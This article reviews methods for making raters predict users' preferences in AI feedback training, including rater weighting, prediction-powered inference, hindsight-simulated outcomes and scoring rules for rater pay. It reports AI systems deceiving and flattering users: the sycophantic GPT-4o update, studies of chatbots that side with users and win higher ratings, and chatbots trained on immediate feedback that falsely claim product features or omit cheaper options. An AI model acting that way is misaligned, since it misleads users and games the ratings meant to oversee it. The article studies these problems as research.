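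Even so, a developer shouldn't expect raters to always match users' choices. In the projection model, a rater with rough evidence about the user matches her choices 76% of the time, which might already be close to the limit. A developer can estimate the limit for a particular product by asking some users to repeat a few comparisons. If the limit is 80% and guessing gives 50%, a rater who matches 70% of choices has achieved two-thirds of the possible improvement over guessing. Users' inconsistency matters less when the developer only wants an average over many users, because much of it cancels out.

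The same study compared automatic judges' choices with users' own. On pairs where participants strongly preferred one answer, existing reward models picked the participant's favorite 58.8% of the time on average, and a language model acting as judge did so 59.6% of the time. A model trained on other participants' choices reached 72.8%. The existing judges could see the stored facts about the user, and they chose the personalized answer much more often than users did. When answers were personalized under ordinary instructions to use those facts where relevant, participants preferred them in 38.7% of comparisons and the plain answers in 41.9%. Human raters who see a user's profile might similarly give too much credit to answers that mention it, and a developer could not detect this without users' own choices.

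### Selecting, weighting and teaching raters

To check raters, a developer can mix answers that users have already rated into the raters' normal work and ask for user-prediction labels. The raters shouldn't know which answers these are. The developer then compares each label with the user's rating. A developer could start with PRISM's ratings, which are public. However, a rater who predicts reactions to PRISM's 50-word answers well may not do so with longer ones.

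The simplest way to use the results is to keep the raters who match users best. Unlike screening by agreement, this doesn't penalize a rater for disagreeing with her colleagues. But a short test misclassifies many raters. Suppose good raters match users 76% of the time, poor ones match them 63% of the time, and the developer keeps anyone who gets at least 35 of 50 items right. About one in five of the poor raters will pass, and about one in eight of the good ones will fail. To reliably tell one good rater from one poor one, the developer needs each of them to label about 190 items.

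Instead of dismissing anyone, the developer can give more accurate raters more weight when several of them label the same pair. If their errors are independent, the best weight for a rater who is right with probability *p* is:

weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

A rater who is right 76% of the time gets a weight of 1.15, and one who is right 63% of the time gets 0.53. When the better rater disagrees with two poorer ones, her choice wins the weighted vote because 1.15 is more than 0.53 + 0.53. The weighted vote here is right 76% of the time, only slightly more often than an ordinary majority vote, which is right 75% of the time.

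Raters who share a taste don't make independent errors, though, and no set of positive weights can fix a mistake they all make. Weighting helps more when some raters have different tastes, and the developer can then use first-party ratings to find out whose tastes are closest to the users'.

The developer can also teach raters by showing them where they went wrong. Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, describe how search companies study real searchers, look for patterns in what outside labelers misunderstand, and write guidelines to correct those misunderstandings. Google's guidelines run to more than 170 pages. In one typical mistake, a labeler doesn't realize that people typed a company's name to reach its website, and so may rate the website no higher than a news article about the company. Collecting more labels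 from the same workers won't fix this.

Feedback of this kind probably works best when it teaches raters something specific about users, since seeing the true percentages didn't stop Krueger and Clement's students from projecting too much. For example, telling raters that users who paste in a broken formula usually want to see the corrected one first might help more than telling them they were wrong about 30% of users. The developer should keep some first-party ratings out of the training material to check whether raters have improved on examples they haven't seen. The developer could also pay raters according to how well they match users' ratings.

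### Choosing an AI labeler at Microsoft

Thomas and colleagues used first-party ratings to select a language model and its instructions instead of selecting people. They work on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which needs labels showing whether a web page is useful for a particular search. Microsoft collected ratings from employees and contractors during their normal searches, and from members of the public. Searchers marked results as good, neutral or bad at or near the time they needed them, with the whole results page in view. By the time of the experiments, the ratings had produced about 2.5 million pairs in which the searcher preferred one result to the other.

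The researchers then looked for the model and prompt whose labels best matched those preferences. They compared GPT-4, using the best prompt they found, with three groups of people.

| Labeler | Accuracy relative to typical crowd workers | Cost relative to typical crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Typical crowd workers | – | 1 |
| Best crowd workers, with training and close supervision | +19% | 5 |
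| Microsoft employees | +24% | 8 |
| GPT-4 | +28% | 1/20 |

GPT-4 was the most accurate and by far the cheapest. The comparison gives only relative accuracy, without error margins, so it is hard to know how much GPT-4's lead over employees matters. If typical crowd workers were right 60% of the time and the reported gains are proportional, employees would have been right 74% of the time and GPT-4 77%. The researchers also tried many prompts and kept the best one, which can make accuracy look higher than it would be on new data.

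The researchers examined that last problem using TREC-Robust, a public collection in which the people who judged the documents had also written the search topics. On 3,000 pairs of queries and documents, GPT-4's agreement with these judges, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.20 to 0.64 depending on which of 32 prompts it was given. In each of 1,000 trials, the researchers chose the prompt that did best on half of the pairs and tested it on the other half, where it always beat the basic prompt they had started with.

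The choice of prompt affected kappa in ways that would have been hard to guess. Asking GPT-4 to score a page's topicality and trustworthiness before giving an overall score raised kappa by 0.21 on average. Telling it that it was a search quality rater lowered kappa by 0.04. Describing which documents should count as relevant, which is similar to giving a rater the user's goal, raised kappa by only 0.06. When the researchers reworded their best prompt in 42 ways without changing its meaning, kappa ranged from 0.50 to 0.72. A developer who writes one sensible prompt and doesn't check it against users could easily end up at the bottom of that range.

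Microsoft still has trained assessors relabel a sample of GPT-4's labels every week. When the two sets of labels differ in a way that suggests a large change, investigators find GPT-4's labels right as often as the assessors'. Thomas and colleagues report that retraining part of Bing's ranking system on the new labels produced about six months' worth of improvement in one step. They caution that web search is a relatively easy case, because language models are trained on web pages and the test searches came with clear descriptions of what people wanted.

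More recent work has trained models directly on users' feedback rather than just choosing a prompt. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used a few hundred choices, and a team at Tencent used about 17,000 ratings.

### Predicting likes and dislikes

Hong, Zeng and colleagues at Tencent built the UXBench benchmark from more than 70,000 interactions with a Chinese AI assistant. The users had agreed to let the company use their conversations for research. In the first of the benchmark's three tasks, a judge reads a conversation and predicts whether the user reacted positively or negatively to the last answer. The task has 1,000 answers with each reaction, so guessing would be right half the time.

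Without giving them training or examples, the researchers asked three people with call-center experience to judge whether the answer would satisfy the user in 50 cases each. These judgments were user-prediction labels, so the researchers could check them against real users' reactions.

| Judge | All cases right | Positive cases right | Negative cases right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three human experts | 68%, 74%, 66% | 56% to 76% | 72% to 76% |
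| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.3% | 89.1% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 85.0% | 65.1% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 55.6% | 99.7% | 11.6% |
| Model trained on user feedback | 77.2% | 82.1% | 72.4% |

(The experts' range for positive cases follows from their other two figures.)

Claude Opus 4.7 was the most accurate of the 26 models that hadn't trained on this feedback. It scored higher than any of the experts, but with only 50 cases, each expert's score has a margin of error of about 13 points. The results therefore can't show whether the best models predict users better than people do.

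The models and the experts differed more clearly in the kinds of errors they made. All 26 models were too optimistic. Each recognized at least 85% of the positive cases, but none recognized more than about 65% of the negative ones. The experts did better than the models on the negative cases and worse on the positive ones. A developer who replaced such experts with an untrained model might get a similar number of labels right but miss more of the unhappy users.

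The reasons users were unhappy are also relevant to projection. Hong, Zeng and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 describe the problem in each negative case, then grouped the descriptions. The largest group was wordiness or repetition, at 34%, while factual errors made up 11%. Length is a matter of taste, on which a rater may differ from the user, and a judge who looks mainly for mistakes would overlook many of these complaints.

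The researchers tried to improve five of the models by changing their instructions. Asking for step-by-step reasoning or giving examples had mixed results. The most reliable method was to have the model infer the user's knowledge of the subject, goal, emotional state and preferred style, then decide whether the answer would satisfy that person. This raised accuracy by 4.54 percentage points on average and made none of the five models worse. The figure is given as a general gain in the paper's text, but as accuracy on negative feedback in a figure caption. If the caption is right, the overall gain could be smaller.

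The same instructions might help human raters. They are more specific than asking someone to imagine being the user, which didn't help in the experiments by Eyal and colleagues. But nobody gave the experts these instructions, and a rater who writes down a guess about the user's preferred style could still base it on the style she prefers herself.

The model in the last row was trained on 8,547 positive and 8,559 negative explicit reactions. It beat Claude Opus 4.7 by only 1.9 points, but it was much better balanced, getting 72% of the negative cases right. The training conversations came from May 2026 and the test conversations from January to March, so the two sets didn't overlap. But both sets came from the same assistant, so the model might do less well with users of another product.

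All of these scores may be higher than a judge would get on ordinary feedback. To build the test, Hong, Zeng and colleagues had language models screen the cases and keep those that seemed credible and representative, among other qualities. This would tend to remove cases where a user disliked an answer for no visible reason, which are the hardest to predict. The paper also reports that people preferred the answer the trained model had rated as good to one it had rated as bad 83.3% of the time. No user had rated either answer, so this figure doesn't measure agreement with users' own ratings.

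In the other two tasks, the trained model judges new answers written by other models. The questions in the second task come from conversations where the user had disliked the original answer, and the trained model approved 57.1% of the answers from the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the third task, where the user has just complained, it approved no more than 12.8% of any model's answers. These rates are estimates of what users would think, and they depend heavily on which model is the judge. On the second task, the trained model approved 39.5% of DeepSeek R1's answers, while GPT-5.2 approved 33.5% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash approved 93.3%.

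### Correcting an average

A developer who only needs to know what share of users are satisfied can correct for a judge's optimism with a method called prediction-powered inference. It combines a large set of labels from raters or a model with a small set of users' ratings. For a mean, the formula is:

corrected mean = (1/N) Σ f(xᵢ) + (1/n) Σ (yⱼ − f(xⱼ))

The first sum covers the *N* answers that only the raters labeled, and f(x) is the raters' label for an answer. The second sum covers the *n* answers that users also rated, and y is the user's rating. The second term measures how far the raters' labels are from users' ratings on average, and adding it removes that error from the total.

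Suppose that raters call 62% of 10,000 answers satisfying. On another 400 answers that users rated as well, the raters say 64% and the users say 55%. The raters are therefore 9 points too high, and the corrected figure is:

62% + (55% − 64%) = 53%

This is slightly lower than the users' own 55%. The raters liked the 400 answers a little more than the 10,000, which suggests that the 400 happened to be slightly better than usual, and the formula adjusts for that.

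How much the raters' labels add depends on how well they track users' ratings of individual answers. The standard error of the corrected figure is:

standard error = √( Var(f) / N + Var(y − f) / n )

If the raters match users on 90% of the 400 answers, the corrected figure has a 95% margin of error of about 3 points, compared with about 5 points from the users' ratings alone. If the raters match users on only 75% of the answers, the margin is again about 5 points, so the raters' 10,000 labels add almost no precision. In that case, giving the raters' labels less weight in the formula works better. The best weight here is about 0.5, which gives an estimate of 54% with a margin of just over 4 points.

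The correction is valid only if the 400 answers are a random sample drawn from the same population as the 10,000. Answers that users chose to rate by clicking a button usually aren't a random sample, since dissatisfied users may be more likely to click. The formula would then count the difference between those users and everyone else as rater error. Developers can reduce this problem by asking randomly chosen users for a rating, although some will still ignore the request.

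Prediction-powered inference also corrects the average without correcting any individual label. If the raters match users on 75% of the 400 answers, they have approved 68 answers that users didn't like and rejected 32 that users did like. The correction depends only on the difference between these numbers, 36 answers or 9%. It doesn't identify the wrong labels, either the 100 in this sample or those among the other 10,000. A reward model trained on those labels would still learn the raters' mistakes.

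The overall correction can even be wrong for every type of answer. Imagine that half of the 400 answers are long and half are short. Users are satisfied with 55% of each, but the raters prefer long answers:

| Type of answer | Raters | Users | Correction needed | After subtracting 9 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 80% | 55% | −25 points | 71% |
| Short | 48% | 55% | +7 points | 39% |
| All | 64% | 55% | −9 points | 55% |

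The total is now right, but the figure for short answers has moved further from the users' figure. A developer who used these numbers to set answer length would still think that users preferred long answers. Calculating a separate correction for each type would fix this, but with only 200 ratings per type, each correction would be about 1.4 times as uncertain as one based on all 400. To change the labels themselves, the developer needs a correction that varies from one answer to the next, such as the regression that adjusts each prediction for the rater's own preference.

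## Using users' later satisfaction as the standard

A rater who predicts users' ratings perfectly will predict when users will approve of flattery and confident mistakes. Suppose a shopper wants the cheapest television that can play 3D films. One answer recommends a cheap model and wrongly claims it can. The other recommends a more expensive model that does play them. A rater who has checked the specifications would prefer the second answer herself, but if she has to predict the shopper's rating, she should pick the first, because the shopper can't see the mistake and will like the price.

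The rater would have produced a better label here by projecting her own preference, because she knows the answer is false and the shopper doesn't. A developer who used users' immediate ratings to test whether she projects too much would treat her dislike of the false answer as a bias to remove.

A developer can reduce this conflict by having experts check facts and asking raters to predict only how users will react to tone, length and level of detail. But this doesn't address flattery, which is largely a matter of tone.

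### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI ran into this conflict in April 2025 with GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time. It finished releasing an update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

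OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings probably made the problem worse because they can favor agreeable answers. But this was an early assessment, and the update also changed other things, including the use of memory and newer data. OpenAI's account includes no comparison of versions with and without the new signal, so we can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

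Users' immediate reactions also failed as a test of the finished model. In a trial before the release, a small group of users seemed to like the update. Some of OpenAI's in-house expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company trusted the users' reactions and released the update. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. The testers, relying on their own impressions, came closer to spotting the problem than the users did.

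In its first statement about the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It planned to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction instead, but didn't explain how it would measure this.

### How people rate answers that side with them

Cheng, Lee and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), tested whether people give higher ratings to an AI model that takes their side. In the most realistic of its three experiments, 800 Americans each recalled a real conflict with another person and discussed it with a model for eight rounds. The model either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it.

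| Participants' response | Effect of the model taking their side (points on a 7-point scale) |
|---|---|
| Quality of the model's responses | +0.46 |
| Trust in the model's ability | +0.43 |
| Trust in the model's integrity | +0.45 |
| Willingness to use it again | +0.61 |
| Belief that they had been in the right | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.49 |

A rater who predicted these participants' ratings accurately would have favored the model that made them less willing to apologize. In the other two experiments, 1,605 people imagined being someone whom online forum users had judged to be in the wrong. They too gave higher ratings to responses that sided with them. Participants often called such responses "objective" or "fair", so they don't seem to have noticed the flattery.

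The experiments compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so part of the gap in ratings may reflect a dislike of criticism. Cheng and colleagues measured people's intentions immediately after the conversation and did not find out whether anyone made up with the other person or later thought less of the advice.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Participants with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it every other day for three weeks. The sycophantic group consistently found the conversations more helpful than the neutral group did, but ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7). In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three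 chatbots without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

To fix this, developers need to ask what happened after the user took the advice. Asking users the same question later won't work, because the sycophantic chatbot was still getting better ratings after three weeks.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence in a commercial product, Anthropic's Claude.ai. In *Who's in Charge?*, they looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Among conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of this had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than usual. This is only a correlation, and people who seek such conversations may simply rate more generously.

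### Asking again after the consequences

The proposed remedy is to use later satisfaction as the standard, meaning the rating a user gives once she knows how the advice turned out. The protocol has four steps:

1. The developer records the question, the answer and the user's immediate rating.
2. The developer waits until the user has acted on the answer and seen the result, or simulates what would have happened.
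3. The developer shows the user the original answer again, asks what she did, and collects a second rating.
4. The developer trains raters or a reward model to predict the second rating.

The last step changes the question raters answer from "What rating will this user give?" to something like "What rating will this user give after a month with the television?" The developer can show raters examples where the two ratings differed, so they learn which kinds of answers disappoint people. If only a few users give a second rating, the developer can use those ratings to correct a larger set of raters' predictions.

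Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, give an example that resembles the shopper's problem. A customer must choose between televisions costing $1,807, $1,475 and $953 and needs one that plays 3D films. The two more expensive ones do, but the specifications of the cheapest don't mention it. One chatbot claims that all three have the feature, so the customer picks the cheapest. Another says that it can't confirm the feature for the cheapest and recommends the $1,475 model. Suppose that the cheapest turns out not to play 3D films, and that the customer would have given these (invented) ratings:

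| | False answer | True answer |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the television bought | $953 | $1,475 |
| Plays 3D films | No | Yes |
| Rating right after the answer | 5 | 4 |
| Rating after a month | 1 | 4 |

The false answer wins if the developer uses the first rating, and loses if the developer uses the second.

How long to wait depends on when the consequences arrive. Liang and colleagues assume that each period's consequences count for a fraction γ of the previous period's. They show that after *N* periods, the consequences still to come can change the difference between two answers by at most this share of the largest possible difference:

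share still unseen = γ^(N+1)

The share falls below 10% after three weeks if γ is 0.5 per week, and after 21 weeks if γ is 0.9. The spreadsheet user can give a useful second rating within minutes, while someone who asked about changing careers might need years.

### Training on simulated outcomes

Waiting is slow, and letting people act on bad advice can harm them. Liang and colleagues therefore simulate the outcome before asking for feedback, a method they call Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS). Their argument for it rests on the difference between two quantities:

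immediate rating ≈ the value of the outcomes the user expects after reading the answer

later rating ≈ the value of the outcomes that follow from what the user does

A chatbot can raise a shopper's immediate satisfaction by making her believe that a television plays 3D films, but it can raise her later satisfaction only by getting her to buy one that does. For this to work, the simulated outcome must not depend on the chatbot's claims. One way to ensure this is to leave the conversation out of the simulator's input.

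The researchers tested RLHS on chatbots that recommended products, restaurants or online courses. Each chatbot had the prices and eight features of three options, while the customer had to ask about the features. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated customers who consulted chatbots from two shops, decided what to buy, and judged which shop gave better service. They made this judgment right after the conversations in the standard version, but after learning about the outcome in RLHS. The researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons for each type of advice.

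They scored how well each customer did and called the score true utility. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one who bought an item without the required feature scored −1. For a customer who bought a suitable item, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price paid. The customer who bought the $1,475 television would score 1, and one who bought the $1,807 model would score 0.82.

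These are the results for shopping chatbots based on a small model, Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction also on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by Llama-3.1-70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Training on immediate feedback produced almost perfect satisfaction, but true utility was −0.71, which means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something unsuitable. Training on feedback given after simulated outcomes made true utility positive, and a much weaker simulator achieved most of the gain. The researchers found the same general pattern for restaurants and courses.

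They then tested two shopping chatbots, based on Llama-3-8B, with 200 people recruited online. Each participant received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, asked one of the chatbots about the options, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement. All participants rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item.

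| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received nearly the same first ratings, but their second ratings differed by more than a point. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, people's first ratings had no significant correlation with true utility, so even predicting those ratings perfectly would have revealed little about who got a suitable product.

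The experiment shows that people lower their ratings when they discover a false claim, but it is a limited test of later satisfaction. Participants typically finished in about five minutes and never owned the product. A real buyer might discover that she rarely watches 3D films and likes the cheap television anyway. The researchers also gave each participant an absolute requirement, so a single fact largely determined whether the advice was good. Learning the outcome would probably help less in judging tone or length, where there may be no such fact to discover.

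Liang and colleagues also checked whether the simulated customers behaved like real ones. In all 10 scenarios, each with 30 people, the language model's output favored the same shop as the majority. That is encouraging, but with only 10 scenarios, the true rate of agreement could be as low as about 70%.

### Delayed ratings from real users

Recommender systems, which choose what to show people on video or news services, often survey users immediately rather than after a delay. Meta trains a model for ranking Facebook videos on users' survey responses, as it explains in *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026). The survey appears while people are scrolling and asks how well a video matches their interests, on a five-point scale, according to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026). Training on these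 responses corrects for the difference between what people watch and what they say interests them, but the responses can't show what people think a month later.

The researchers behind POPROX, a news recommender built for experiments, survey the same readers repeatedly. In *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025), they say they know of little or no published research on how users' experience of recommender systems changes over time.

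In *You Know What You Will Like* (2026), members of MovieLens, a film recommendation site, guessed how they would rate films and later entered their actual ratings. When at least 30 days had passed, the guesses correlated with the ratings at 0.69, compared with 0.44 for the site's own predictions. After six months or more, the correlations were 0.59 and 0.33. However, after 90 days, some trained recommenders ranked films more accurately than the members' guesses did, though only 27 members had enough ratings for that comparison.

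These results suggest that people's early judgments predict their later ones reasonably well when the question is about taste and nobody is trying to persuade them. A developer may therefore not need second ratings for questions about length or tone. However, a correlation of 0.69 leaves about half the variation in later ratings unexplained.

Researchers have followed up chatbot users too, mostly by measuring their wellbeing instead of asking them to rate the advice again. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a month-long experiment with chatbots that either sought or avoided a personal relationship with the user. The relationship-seeking chatbots improved people's mood more during conversations, but this effect shrank with repeated use, and they did not improve wellbeing in the long run. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025)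 compares the perceived quality of AI and human advice, and recommends delayed follow-ups to find out whether the advice works.

Developers may not have to wait for every second rating. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a recommender that predicts a reward weeks in advance and updates the prediction as early signs come in. In a trial on a service with hundreds of millions of users, it did better than methods that used only early signs or only the final reward. An assistant's developer could treat a returned product or a repeated question as an early sign of a low second rating. But early signs are useful only if they predict the later ratings, and a thumbs-up for a flattering answer may not predict a high second rating.

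### Why a later rating can mislead

Many users never give a second rating. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), 1,182 users of the chatbot service Character.AI completed a first survey, but only 439 (37.1%) completed another about a year later. If 80% of those who replied to a follow-up like this were satisfied, the share among all the original users could be anywhere from 30% (if everyone who dropped out was dissatisfied) to 93% (if they were all satisfied). The researchers used a Heckman correction, which models who returns together with what they report, but it relies on assumptions about the people who left. A developer can reduce the problem by paying for replies and asking sooner.

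Luck also affects the second rating. A television can break in its first week even if the recommendation was sound. Such accidents mostly cancel out over many users, but they can still skew the results when the developer trains on choices between answers. Suppose 70% of users later rate risky advice 5 and the rest rate it 1, while all users rate safe advice 4. The risky advice has the lower average (3.8), but it wins 70% of comparisons, so a standard reward model would score it higher. Training on the ratings themselves would avoid this.

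A user's situation can also improve for reasons unrelated to the advice. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) compared people who had one session with a chatbot with a group who only completed assessments. The chatbot group was less distressed after a week, but both groups continued to improve over the following month. Without the comparison group, the researchers might have credited the chatbot with all of the improvement.

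Some users never learn that an assistant misled them. Sharma and colleagues found that some users regretted sending messages the AI had written for them, but that most users who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them still held those beliefs at the end of the conversation. Such a user might sincerely give a high rating both times. The user with hypertension might also never connect a rise in her blood pressure with an answer about coffee.

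RLHS has the same weakness when customers learn only about the item they bought. In one case that Liang and colleagues describe as a failure, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Models at $950 and $770 both had them, but the chatbot mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it and had no reason to complain, because it had adjustable racks. Training on outcomes can therefore replace false claims with omissions.

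Memory causes further errors. A user may forget what the answer said or remember a cautious suggestion as a promise, so the protocol shows her the answer again. Rereading it won't prevent hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as predictable once it has happened. A shopper whose television breaks may blame the assistant for not warning her, even if nobody could have predicted the fault. Asking separately whether the answer was accurate and whether she is happy with the result might help, though the result could still affect how she judges the answer.

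Finally, the assistant may change the user's tastes before the second rating. In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people with the sycophantic chatbot felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives, and this narrower gap partly explained their lower satisfaction with real social interactions. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants in two of the chatbot groups became less comfortable asking other people for advice after a week. If an assistant makes its users need more reassurance, they may later rate it highly for providing it. Their second ratings would be honest but would not show whether the change was good for them.

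### What simulation avoids and adds

A simulated outcome solves some of these problems better than others.

| Problem with real follow-ups | With a simulated outcome |
|---|---|
| Dropout and long waits | Avoided, because every answer gets an outcome at once |
| Luck | Reduced, if the developer simulates each case many times and averages |
| Users who never learn the truth | Avoided only if the simulation reveals facts that the user wouldn't discover |
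| Forgetting | Avoided, because the conversation is still on the screen |
| Hindsight bias | Remains, because the evaluator still judges the answer after seeing the result |
| Tastes changed by the assistant | Ignored, if the simulated user's preferences never change |

Simulation also adds errors. Liang and colleagues argue that a simulator's mistakes are less harmful than a user's false expectations because the chatbot can't cause the simulator's mistakes by making false claims. This removes the incentive to deceive, but the chatbot will still learn from a consistent mistake. If the simulator exaggerates the danger of coffee for people with hypertension, for example, training will favor needlessly alarming answers. Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that a simple simulation may miss consequences that unfold in several stages.

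A simulator for shopping only needs to check whether a product has a feature, but one for advice about a quarrel with a friend would have to predict how the friend would react and how the user would feel afterwards. If a paid rater then judges the simulated result on the user's behalf, she may again project her own taste onto the user, about how much a lost friendship or a wasted $953 matters. A developer could measure this projection by collecting second ratings from a random sample of real users and comparing them with the ratings based on simulated outcomes.

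## Paying raters for accurate predictions

Raters who earn the same amount for every label have little reason to work out what a user wants. A rater comparing explanations for a user's spreadsheet question is paid the same whether she picks the one she likes in a few seconds or rereads the question for signs that the user is in a hurry. Several payment schemes reward her for predicting the user's choice. The simplest compares her predictions with users' own answers. Others compare her answers with those of other raters, which can reward raters for tastes they share.

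### Scoring predictions against users' choices

Suppose a rater states the probability *p* that a user will prefer the long answer. The developer knows the user's choice, *y*, which is 1 for the long answer and 0 for the short one. One common payment formula is the quadratic score:

score = 1 − (p − y)²

If the rater believes the probability is 0.7, her possible reports compare as follows:

| Report | Score if the user prefers long (70%) | Score if the user prefers short (30%) | Expected score |
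|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

Her honest report does best. Writing *q* for her belief, the expected score is:

expected score = 1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)²

The last term is zero only when she reports what she believes. A formula with this property is a proper scoring rule. Some reasonable-looking formulas lack it. If the developer paid 1 − |p − y|, the same rater would expect to earn 0.58 by reporting 0.7 and 0.70 by reporting 1, so she would earn more by exaggerating.

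Suppose a rater loves long answers and sincerely believes that a user will prefer the longer answer with probability 0.7, when the true probability is 0.4. Her average score will be 0.67, whereas reporting 0.4 would have earned her 0.76. The difference of 0.09 is the square of her error. If a perfect score is worth 10 cents, projecting her taste costs her less than a cent per item. Finding the right probability might take another 30 seconds of reading, which is worth 10 cents to someone who values her time at $12 an hour. The developer would have to pay about $1.10 for a perfect score to make the reading worthwhile. Much of that money would not reward reading, because a rater who reports 0.5 every time without reading anything scores 0.75.

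Paying raters also doesn't give them any more evidence about what the user wants, so it should help most when they could already tell this but don't bother to. It will probably help less when they try and fail, as many of Hoch's subjects did.

Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, notes that the guarantee of honesty holds only for people who care solely about their average payment. A rater who dislikes risk may move her reports towards 0.5, which guarantees her a score of 0.75. The developer can avoid this by using the score as her chance of winning a fixed prize. A higher expected score then always gives her a better chance of winning, whatever her attitude to risk.

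The developer can pay raters for accurate predictions without collecting every user's choice. As Lehmann notes, a proper scoring rule still rewards honesty when each report has only some chance of being scored. If the developer scores one item in 20 and pays 20 times as much for it, the rater's expected pay is the same, provided she can't tell which items will be scored.

### Hidden check items

A developer can also base raters' pay on how well they predict users' ratings of the user-rated answers mixed into their ordinary work. Hidden items like these, whose correct labels the developer already knows, are called check items.

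*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) describes a rule of thumb that the number of check items should equal the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. A rater who labels 400 items would see 20 checks. But preference labels may need far more. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated how many labels a company must inspect to tell an attentive rater from one who sometimes guesses. For three of four preference datasets, the company would have to inspect between 100 and 500 labels, even with an ideal test that used the true share of people who preferred each answer. They consider this impractical for a rater who produces 1,000 labels a week, since the company could hire the inspectors to do the labeling instead.

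The number is so high because many pairs are close calls. If 95% of people would prefer the same answer, two attentive people agree about 90% of the time, and a rater who guesses on a fifth of items agrees with an attentive person 82% of the time. The developer could usually detect that difference with about 120 checks. If only 72% of people would prefer the same answer, those agreement rates fall to 60% and 58%, and the developer would need about 3,700 checks.

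One solution is to check raters only on pairs with a clear winner. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) recommend using a few tens to a hundred checks that have nearly certain answers and look like ordinary items. They find candidates by selecting the pairs a reward model is most confident about.

They also tried paying raters for passing such checks. They recruited 90 people on Prolific and asked them to choose the safer of two responses to each of nine requests. Anyone who got both check items right received a bonus worth half the basic fee. For half the participants, the checks looked like the other items. The rest saw the same two checks with an added sentence telling them which response to select.

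| Type of check | Accuracy of people who passed | Accuracy of people who failed |
|---|---|---|
| Looks like an ordinary item | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Tells the rater what to select | 90.3% | 83.3% |

(Accuracy is the share of the other seven items on which people matched the dataset's existing labels.)

The lookalike checks separated careful people from careless ones somewhat better, but with 45 people in each group and seven scored items per person, the difference could easily be due to chance. The experiment also can't show that the bonus made anyone more careful, because everyone could earn it.

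Checks with clear answers also do little to correct projection, because a rater who projects and a rater who thinks hard about the user will both pass an item on which everybody agrees. The checks could even reward projection if the reward model that selects them learned from raters' own-preference labels. That model may be most confident about pairs where one answer is long, because raters love long answers. A developer who wants to pay for accurate predictions needs checks on which raters' tastes often differ from users' choices, with the answers coming from users. Many of these will be close calls, so the developer will need a lot of them.

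Raters may also learn to recognize the checks, then concentrate on those items and rush through the rest. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) warns that workers can identify check items collectively. Suppose a developer has a pool of 100 checks and shows each rater 20. Two raters who compare their items will find about four checks in common, and if each ordinary item goes to only one rater, every item they share must be a check. The developer can make this harder by replacing the pool regularly and sending some ordinary items to several raters. A check's format can also reveal it, since PRISM's 50-word answers would stand out beside six-paragraph ones.

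Liu, Wang and colleagues suggest showing raters some items twice and basing their pay on how consistently they answer. This method doesn't require known answers and, in their calculations, can require inspecting far fewer items when most pairs are close calls. But a rater who projects her own taste by always choosing the longer answer is perfectly consistent, so the developer would pay her in full.

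### Paying for agreement

When no user's answer is available, the simplest scheme is to pay raters when their labels match each other's. Lehmann traces this scheme to a 2004 computer game by von Ahn and Dabbish, in which two players saw the same image and scored points if they described it with the same words. The game produced large numbers of image labels cheaply.

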